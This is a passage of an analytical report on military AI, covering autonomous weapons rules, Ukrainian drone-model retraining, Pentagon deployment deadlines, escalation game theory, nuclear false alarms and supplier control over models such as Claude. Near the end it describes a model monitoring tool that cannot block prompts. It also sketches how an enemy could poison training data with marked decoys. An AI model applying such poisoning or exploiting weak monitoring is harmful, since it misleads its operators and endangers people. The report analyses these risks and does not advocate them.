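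The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. A ship's automatic gun firing at a missile would remain legal under this proposal, though people often describe it as a campaign to ban all autonomous weapons.

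The case for banning weapons that target people rests mostly on the difficulty of recognizing who is protected. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected, and the signs may be as slight as a dropped rifle or a raised hand. According to the working paper, it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The paper also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. In December, after the conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for this ban.

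Better recognition software weakens the argument that these weapons cannot recognize surrender, and a current model may well detect a raised hand. Human drone pilots who see a raised hand on a jittery video feed do not always spare the soldier either. But to decide lawfully, the weapon would also have to distinguish real surrender from a trick by an enemy who knows which gesture stops its attack. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that a machine should not decide who dies at all, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection.

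Any new rules would be hard to verify. A drone that tracks a target chosen by an operator can be physically identical to one that selects its own, and a software update may turn one into the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't learn much about what a drone does by looking at it. Rules on use are somewhat easier to check after an attack, if the force must record the area, time limit and target type it set.

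Treaty supporters point to blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995 before any army used them widely. Autonomous guidance is a harder case because armies at war already want it badly. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC said a race towards greater autonomy was well under way.

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons must now negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, without the United States, Russia or China, and those treaties reduced the use of both weapons. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same governments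 would have to decide whether to give up drones that keep working when the radio link fails.

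## Learning between battles: data, retraining and updates

A drone that finds its target despite jamming in March might miss in May because the enemy has changed the jamming or hung netting over its trucks. Keeping the drone useful requires a slower loop around the decision loop. Crews record what happened, annotators label the recordings, engineers retrain the model or rewrite the software, testers check the new version, and units install it. This process repeats as the opponent adapts.

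In the netting case, the drones' video shows trucks that the software failed to mark. Annotators draw a box around each truck and label it, and engineers train the model on these images together with the old ones. Testers then try the model on footage that was not used in training, including footage of civilian vehicles. Some faults can be fixed without retraining. For example, the Air Force planning software that proposed an infrared weapon on a cloudy day needed weather data and a rule about cloud.

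### How a worse drone can win

In a hypothetical war, two sides each launch 100 drones a week. One side's drones hit their targets 80% of the time when new but get an update only every 26 weeks. The other side's drones hit 60% of the time when new and get an update every two weeks. Enemy countermeasures lower each drone's hit rate by five percentage points a week, down to a minimum of 10%, and an update restores the original rate.

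| Week | Better drone, hits that week | Better drone, total | Worse drone, hits that week | Worse drone, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 350 | 60 | 290 |
| 10 | 35 | 575 | 55 | 575 |
| 15 | 10 | 675 | 60 | 865 |
| 26 | 10 | 785 | 55 | 1,495 |

The worse drone catches up in week 10 and has nearly twice as many hits by week 26. But the better drone would have finished ahead in a war as short as the 38-day US campaign in Iran. It also finishes ahead over the full six months if countermeasures lower hit rates by only one point a week, averaging 67.5 hits a week to the worse drone's 59.5. Frequent updates therefore matter most in a long war against an opponent who learns quickly, such as the war in Ukraine.

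### Ukraine's footage

Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors record the front in Ukraine, and much of the material passes through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system. The German broadcaster DW reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes a day.

Engineers need labels as well as footage to train a model that recognises targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a training platform with 5 million annotated frames that show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 25 frames a second, that equals about 56 hours of video. The frames are more useful for training than 56 hours of continuous video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical, because they come from tens of thousands of flights. If labelling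 a frame takes 30 seconds, 20 people could label the whole set in about a year. A foreign company could easily pay for the labelling, but it has no other source of such footage.

The ministry reports that a detection system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not give a false alarm rate or explain how it counted targets that both the software and the people watching missed.

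Ukraine's government opened the data to outside developers in March 2026. Companies have to apply, and the ministry rejects any that have owners or managers with Russian ties, own businesses in Russia, or are under sanctions. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a separate platform that the government built with Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Much of their work there is on drones that intercept other drones.

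Foreign governments want access to the data too, and Ukraine has used this in its diplomacy. In January, ThePrint reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations. Germany reached an agreement in April and Britain in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects.

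The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promises in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* data that partners can train models without direct access to sensitive databases, so DW's description of this as "direct access" to the footage is too strong. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset, and that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to protect its troops. A stolen copy would help Russia work out which objects the models recognise badly. But because of the delay, a foreign company starts each update cycle with older footage than a Ukrainian unit has.

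Russia is building its own platform. The state outlet Sputnik reported in October that more than 40 organisations had joined (*Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*, 2026), but it is unclear how much footage they can use. Analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* say Russia's existing data systems are a patchwork that mainly serves higher commanders. They add that Russia relied on Western servers and now needs its own cloud storage.

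### How long a reply takes

Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, estimated in 2025 that Russia and Ukraine developed new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The journalist David Axe cites this estimate in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA and gives an example. In October 2025, Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine fitted many more drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year.

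Ukraine therefore needed roughly two months to blunt the tactic. Axe credits the thermal cameras, but Russian losses were also very heavy in December, and the published figures cannot be used to separate the two causes.

The best-dated sequence of updates is for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in the drone's anti-jamming antenna. Russia was using a corrected design by January 2025 and introduced further versions in March, June and near the end of the year.

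CSIS describes this loop as "measured in weeks", based on one drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after workers had installed its satellite receiver. That shows how fast Russia delivers drones, but not how fast it learns. The corrected antenna appeared about eight months after interceptions peaked, and the later versions came two to six months apart. Trying an idea on one drone can take days, but putting it on thousands takes much longer. Ukrainians first found an improvised communications box taped to a Geran in November 2023, but it was not on nearly all Gerans until June 2025.

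All of these examples involve new hardware. Software should spread faster because it doesn't have to be manufactured, but the Ukrainian ministry has not said how long it takes to retrain a model on new footage and load it onto drones at the front.

Organisation explains part of the speed. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that in most Ukrainian units the people who fly the drones also help to modify them, and good ideas spread through messaging apps and personal contacts. He contrasts this with Western armies, whose contracts often prevent units from repairing their own equipment. CSIS adds that US rules treat a fielded weapon as a finished product, so changing it requires a formal proposal, but concedes that most such rules have defensible reasons. Axe puts the American development cycle at three or four years. The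 US military has noticed the gap. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* that in October it presented a new drone unit whose stated goal is "adaptation dominance".

### Thirty days from release to deployment

In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. He made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning those set by the department rather than by Congress. The obstacles he lists include testing and certification. On a plain reading, the board could also waive the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, because the directive is an internal order.

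Hegseth justified this by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research refers to whether a system does what its developers and users intend, but in a bureaucracy can mean agreement between offices. If he meant it in the AI research sense, he was accepting a risk from the models and not just poor coordination between offices.

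The department bases its case for speed on experience. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that earlier programmes kept developers away from users and often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem. Maven improved after engineers began working alongside the people who used it. Stanley also said his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. When updates are delayed, staff have to keep using an old model with known faults that a newer one may already have fixed.

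That is a good argument for frequent updates, but the 30-day rule covers only some of them. Ukrainian updates start with something that went wrong at the front, while the American deadline starts when a company releases a product, whether or not it fixes a problem that soldiers have reported. For the school in Minab, correcting the outdated database entry within 30 days of the analyst's discovery would have done far more good than a newer language model, which would have used the same entry.

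Open Arsenal, another of the strategy's seven priority projects, is closer to the Ukrainian cycle. It is meant to turn technical intelligence, such as the findings from a captured enemy drone, into weapons "in hours not years". That is plausible for a software change, such as teaching a detection system to recognise the new drone, but not for a new missile, which takes longer to build and test.

### Testing has not kept up

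In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon needed to remove old barriers, but argue that it did not build enough capacity to test the AI systems it now admits. On 1 May the department raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline and called for reliable and controllable AI, but it neither made an office responsible for ensuring this nor funded the work.

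If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every four months, the department would have to test one about every two weeks. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to government auditors cited by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Kane and Chaudhry also cite high rates of invented answers from a 2025 benchmark. Those rates are a poor guide to current models, but the shortage of testers exists regardless.

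Speed and testing conflict less than this argument might suggest. Suppose testers want to know whether an update has raised the share of friendly vehicles that a model mistakes for enemy ones from 1% to 2%. About 2,300 labelled images of friendly vehicles for each version would usually be enough, and a computer can process them in minutes. If the images already exist, thirty days is ample time for this test. Finding out how officers use a new model under pressure takes longer and needs people, so unfilled posts may be a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

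### The July deadline

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects. Their claim that it had made no statements about the projects' status is overstated, because Stanley had described the projects to Congress in May and the Pentagon had announced Agent Network in June. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* and a notice from the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, show some activity in other projects.

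| Project | Purpose | Public sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Give staff access to commercial language models | Over 1.2 million users by May |
| Agent Network | AI agents for planning and targeting | Launch on 25 June, with named suppliers |
| Swarm Forge | Find tactics for AI-enabled weapons | Tests under way in May, 25 companies in a later event |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation | DARPA call for proposals, still open on 9 July |
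| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons | Programming event in June |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | The same programming event |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and measurable | Pacific command as joint leader |

GenAI.mil had probably met the requirement before the deadline, since so many people were already using it. For the other projects, a launch or a competition does not amount to a unit showing that a tool works. The projects report monthly to the deputy secretary, so some demonstrations may have happened in private, but there seems to be no public account of their results. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in late November, after the Pentagon had renamed its AI office, outside experts were still asking for the kind of public information the office used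 to provide.

### What a hasty update can break

In the hypothetical drone war, the side with frequent updates would stay ahead even if half of them were faulty. If each faulty update cut its hit rate to 20% for two weeks, it would still average 39 hits a week, compared with 30 for the side with the better drone. This is the strongest reason to accept imperfect updates. But the calculation includes only hits on the enemy, and an update that also made drones attack ambulances might not lower the hit rate.

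An update can introduce new faults even when it improves average performance. Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and a new one gets 940. The new model may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 20. Officers who learned where the old model failed will keep closely checking the kinds of cases that have been fixed, and will trust the new model on the kinds it now gets wrong. If they need two weeks to learn a model's limits and get a new model every month, they spend about half their time using a model they do not know well. A list of the cases that got worse would help them more than a higher overall score.

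Training data can also be unrepresentative. Ukraine's footage shows mostly Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields and towns, so a model trained on it may do badly with Chinese ships in the Pacific. When jamming cuts a drone's video link, the drone sends back no pictures of what went wrong, which leaves gaps in the data where the software most needs to improve. Antoniuk reports that the first British product from the partnership will help guard a defence site against "protestors and hostile actors". Developers can't use footage of Russian infantry to measure how well the product tells a protester from an intruder, so they will need to test it on people near a British site.

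An enemy can corrupt the data on purpose. If Russian troops put the same odd marking on hundreds of decoys, and annotators spotted the decoys and labeled them harmless, the model could learn to ignore anything with that marking, including real tanks. A fast update cycle would send the mistake to the front sooner, but it would also speed up the correction once someone noticed. An enemy could also attack the software that handles the data. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Harper, 2026), an Army official warned that vulnerable AI agents on the Army's networks would give attackers more targets.

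Commercial software companies limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. An army could do the same with a few units, but the rest would get the update a few days later, and the enemy would see the new version before most of the army had it.

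## What happens when both sides speed up

Russia and Ukraine keep updating their drones because each has to keep up with the other. Two armed forces could drop human approval of attacks for the same reason, even if both would prefer to keep it. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who backed Project Maven, has asked how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" and make worse decisions faster. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official, fears an arms race in speed and repeated Work's question on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit.

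### The delegation game

In a simple game theory model of this race, each side either keeps human approval or delegates the decision to machines. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the side choosing the row, and the second is its value to the opponent. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Opponent keeps approval | Opponent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
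| **Delegate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the opponent keeps human approval, delegating earns 4 instead of 3, because the faster side attacks first. If the opponent delegates, delegating earns 2 instead of 1. Both sides therefore delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither government is reckless or misjudges the other.

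The Cipher Brief article on human review makes a similar argument, with its best example drawn from cyber defence. An industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes two days to approve a repair will often be too late. The article accepts that a missile strike, unlike most bad repairs, cannot be undone. It also claims that America's adversaries are moving to machine speed faster than the United States, but gives no evidence about their armed forces.

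### What would change the payoffs

The first table leaves out accidents. Suppose the risk that an automated system attacks by mistake cuts the payoff for delegating alone from 4 to 2.5. If its opponent keeps human approval, a side now does better by keeping it too (3 against 2.5). If its opponent delegates, it still does better by delegating (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

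The choice then depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that the opponent keeps approval, the two options are worth:

keep approval: 3p + 1(1 − p)

delegate: 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

Keeping approval is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts *p* at 60% will delegate, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and its opponent may too.

| Invented case | Lone delegator gets | Its opponent gets | Each gets if both delegate | Trust needed to keep approval |
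|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Accident risk for a lone delegator | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The same, but the slower side can survive a first strike | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 29% |
| Accident risk for every delegator | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

A force that can absorb a first strike and hit back loses less by being slow, so it needs much less trust in its opponent to choose restraint. In the last row, keeping human approval is best whatever the opponent does. That row may be more realistic than the second, since two automated systems facing each other should have at least as many accidents as one. However, an accident can also hurt the side that kept human approval, which would make restraint less attractive again.

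Verification would raise *p*, but a rule about human approval, like the proposed rules on autonomous drones, is hard to verify because compliance depends on software. Scharre points out that no state would let a rival inspect its nuclear operations closely enough to check. He also argues that the United States doesn't need verification to keep people in charge of nuclear launches if automating them would be a mistake anyway. If he is right, the last row of the game applies to nuclear weapons. It probably doesn't apply to a warship's defence against incoming missiles, where a slow decision may sink the ship.

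Nobody has measured these payoffs for any pair of countries, so the game can show which facts would matter but not which row describes the United States and China.

### Flash war

Even if neither side wants a war, their automated systems might start one by reacting to each other. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. The market recovered. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading when a price moves too fast, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Scharre wrote in an article republished by his think tank, CNAS (2018), that battlefields have no such device.

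White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes how the military version might unfold. Commanders using what White calls a "predict-act" system set a confidence threshold in advance, and the system acts by itself once a prediction passes it. In White's scenario, a sensor fault leads one side's system to predict an attack with high confidence and act first. The other side's system responds, and both sides are fighting before any leader knows a crisis has begun.

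A little arithmetic shows what speed contributes. Suppose each side answers every hostile move with one that is *r* times as strong. If *r* is below 1, the moves shrink and their total strength settles at:

total = 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is twice the first move, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times. If *r* is 1.1, the moves keep growing, and the twentieth response is 6.7 times as strong as the first move. Whether the exchange keeps escalating depends on how strongly each side responds, while speed only determines how long people have to intervene. Leaders have nearly three weeks before the twentieth response if responses come once a day, but just over three minutes if they come every ten seconds.

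The time weapons take to reach their targets slows most such exchanges. Scharre notes that AI doesn't make missiles or aircraft much faster, and estimates that even a large missile exchange would last several hours. Cyberattacks are the exception; some have disabled Ukrainian systems within seconds. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks, or in a local clash between drones and air defences already within range of each other.

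The flash crash is good evidence that fast automated systems can amplify each other's reactions in ways their designers did not foresee. Military systems might do the same, but this is an inference by analogy, since no known war has started this way. Trading programs also interact every day under the rules of shared exchanges, while the systems of rival armed forces rarely interact before a crisis. This gives the military systems fewer chances to set each other off, but it also makes it harder for their developers to find the fault in advance.

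### Misread signals and false data

AI could leave less time for diplomacy by speeding up a war or by creating an incident whose cause nobody understands. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from a group of American and Chinese experts whose work helps inform official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, they said, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it.

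Some strategists see the loss of time as an advantage. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that AI can limit an adversary's options and "compress opportunities for political intervention". This may help a force that has already decided to fight, but when both sides want to end a crisis, it also removes opportunities to do so.

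Automation also makes actions harder to interpret. When a warship fires, the other side has to judge whether the ship's government ordered the attack, its captain panicked or its software failed. Scharre argues that people can follow deliberately vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. Current language models can interpret such an order too, but two navies' models may set different limits on self-defence, and neither navy would know the other's limits. A government could admit that an attack was an accident, although no model in Payne's tournament did so.

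Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) describe a slower way the same danger could arise. If machines replace soldiers, a government takes less political risk in starting a limited conflict, and a limited conflict between equals can escalate. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how governments will behave, and they may also feel less pressure to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot.

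Opponents can also cause misreadings on purpose. Raska warns that false data fed to an AI system can cause targeting mistakes or unintended escalation. The attacker can't fully control the result. For example, if a force blinds an enemy's radar network to protect a conventional air raid, and those radars also warn of nuclear attack, the enemy's software may classify the loss as the start of a nuclear attack.

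In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite wargames with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could hack the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. The players faced no real consequences, but because they were people, the result doesn't depend on how a language model treats a game.

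White wants commanders to demand near-certainty from their systems in an ambiguous crisis. This protects against random sensor errors, but much less against a forger who knows what the software looks for and can produce data that scores 99%. White also recommends a defensive posture or standing by as the automatic response to uncertainty. That is safer for both sides, though it gives an enemy who is about to attack a reason to create uncertainty first.

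### Minutes to decide about nuclear weapons

Nuclear command has to ensure that weapons always work when a leader gives a valid order and never work without one, and these requirements conflict. A leader who fears losing missiles in their silos may also want to launch them on warning, before the incoming missiles land.

AI can give leaders more time to decide how to respond to an attack, while new missiles that arrive sooner or with less warning reduce that time. In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Detecting it and briefing the leader takes 10 minutes and carrying out a launch order takes 5, so the leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that halves the time for detection and briefing would raise this to 15. If the missile takes only 15 minutes to arrive, the leader has 5 minutes to decide with the software and none without it.

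The best-known false alarm shows why people need time to check a warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. By his own account, he still thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

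Petrov had good reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, and that the satellites detect 99% of attacks but give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm then has only a 9% chance of being real. If an independent radar with the same error rates confirms it, the chance rises to 99%. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to 0.1%. Even with such an accurate sensor, a machine that launched at the first alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The second check helps this much only if it is independent, so a single AI system that merges both feeds and misreads them together would lose most of the benefit.

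Scharre's interviewer suggested that a modern language model might reason as Petrov did. Scharre replied that it might, but nobody could say how reliably, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test it on. Today's models could very likely list all of Petrov's reasons, partly because their training data includes accounts of him. They are still hard to test, and the next false alarm will probably have a different cause.

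The Soviet Union tried to compute the danger of a surprise attack with a program called VRYAN. It used supposed signs of American preparations, such as stocks in blood banks and the movements of political leaders. According to Scharre, KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they supplied worthless ones. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the data mostly confirmed what Soviet leaders already feared, which contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. The software reinforced the leaders' fears, and better algorithms would not have corrected the reports it relied on.

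Scharre proposes a safer use of AI, which is to make the case that an alarm is false and list possible causes to check, such as a training tape left in the system or a research rocket. The tool would also produce a case against a real warning. Leaders can accept that if enough of their weapons would survive an attack, but it would worry leaders whose forces might not.

### The fear of losing hidden launchers

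Many nuclear missiles are safe because they move around on submarines or trucks and an enemy doesn't know where they are. If AI could find them in satellite images and other data, an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. That would weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

Scharre thinks a disarming strike of this kind is extremely unlikely to succeed, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6%. At 99%, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%. The attacker would need nearly perfect information about every launcher at the same moment, and missile defences good enough to stop missiles from any that survived. The calculation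 assumes that launchers survive or are destroyed independently, so a breakthrough that exposed all of them at once would be much more dangerous.

The defender may act on the fear anyway, by building more weapons or planning to launch them earlier. Scharre believes that China's nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American drones, satellites and other systems, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes China's reasons as uncertain. The build-up was one reason the United States and Russia let New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces, expire in February 2026 without a successor.

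### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also delegate to a machine to frighten its opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, as long as the other driver can still steer. Letting a machine carry out a nuclear threat could work the same way, because the opponent can no longer hope that the leader will lose their nerve.

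This changes the delegation game. A side that delegates alone still gets a payoff of 4 because its opponent backs down, but if both delegate, each gets only 0.5. The best reply to an opponent that delegates is to keep human approval and back down. Each side therefore has a reason to delegate first, no matter how terrible an accident between two machines would be.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats would work, using two samples of the British public and 117 members of the UK Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles there. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, people would control the launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically. The public read one version, and the MPs read both. The table compares the automated threat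 with the human-controlled one.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, could be chance |
| Willingness to defy it | Down | Down, could be chance | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, could be chance |

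In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 11% strongly opposed defying the threat under human control. The researchers then removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, and automation no longer had a clear effect on willingness to defy the threat.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. They put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, yet about ten fewer of the 117 would have defied the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to a machine. The sample is small, the crisis was imaginary, and the scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which would be hard to establish in practice. The experiment is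 therefore modest evidence that leaders could be tempted to automate a threat, but it doesn't show that the threat would succeed.

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Dead Hand. Once activated, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. Such a system may calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure their country would retaliate even if they were killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

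### Why speed may matter less

Better information is the most promising way for AI to make a crisis safer. A government that can see its rival's bombers are still on the ground has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But software that can confirm a rival's missile trucks are in their garages can also help to target them. Whether it makes a crisis safer depends partly on whether the rival believes enough trucks would survive an attack to retaliate.

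Leaders can also choose to slow down. Annett proposes changing where humans hold authority as a conflict develops. People would approve the decisions that commit a country to a course of action, and only supervise where speed matters most. The fastest systems now in use mostly defend ships and bases, and a government can let a ship shoot down a missile automatically, then take three days to decide whether to retaliate. This works as long as somebody notices in time that a routine decision has become a grave one.

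Secure retaliatory forces are the strongest reason for calm. If a country can answer an attack just as well next week as in the next ten minutes, its enemy gains little from being faster. Some statistical studies find that crises involving nuclear-armed states are more likely to end without violence, although other researchers dispute the methods. All of these studies cover periods before present-day AI. In a 2021 survey of 85 experts, a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increased the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, though this is informed opinion rather than measurement.

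### Promises to keep people in charge

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). Britain and France have made similar commitments. Scharre would like Russia to join them and all five countries to say what the principle means in practice. It clearly forbids letting a machine order a launch, but it is less clear how it applies to software that shows a president a 97% chance of an attack and four minutes left.

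The United States and China have since gone further in their stated commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026).

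*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's wording more fully. He made two different promises, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would rule out a ship's automatic missile defence unless switching it on counts as involvement. The second would allow a great deal of automation below the level of a major attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In the same week, the United States was helping to block binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

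Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other arms control agreements. A country gives up little by banning automated launch if its leaders never wanted it. For the same reason, the ban will change little unless it also covers the software that advises those leaders.

The incident channel may be more useful than the broader promise, because it can work without inspections. If a naval drone fires by mistake, the government that owns it can say so within minutes. The other government still has to decide whether to believe this, and will have more reason to do so if earlier calls about smaller incidents were accurate.

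## Who supplies the AI, and who can restrict or withdraw it

Governments that promise to keep people in charge of military AI buy most of that AI from private companies. In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its language model Claude, which reads reports and helps draft plans inside the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon then labelled the company a national security risk, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

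### From the chip to the strike

When staff plan a strike with Maven, chips in a data centre run the language model. Palantir's platform gives the model its documents and displays its answers, a classified network carries the data, and an officer decides what to do with the result.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What they could do | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | NVIDIA, cloud companies such as Amazon | Refuse new orders, stop running a data centre | Months for a cloud company, years for a chip factory |
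| Language model | Anthropic, then its competitors | Refuse a contract, train the next version to refuse some tasks | About six months |
| Integrating platform | Palantir | Withhold updates and support, choose which models to connect | Probably years |
| Classified networks | The Pentagon, with cloud companies | Keep a supplier's product off the network | A new supplier may need over a year of vetting |
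| Military user | The commands | Ignore the tool or switch it off | No time, if staff can still work without it |

The Pentagon set a six-month deadline for removing Claude, and Anthropic's security vetting took 18 months. The other times are rough estimates. A chip company can't recall chips it has already delivered, so the bigger danger to the chip supply is a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

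A supplier can change an ordinary chatbot overnight, but Anthropic cannot do this with Claude Gov, its model for national security users. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement using evidence the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic hands over a finished copy of the model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy or see what users type. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

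Anthropic therefore has influence each time it releases a new version. The Pentagon could keep using an old version, but it wants new models within 30 days of release, so developers have frequent opportunities to change what their models will do.

### How the dispute began

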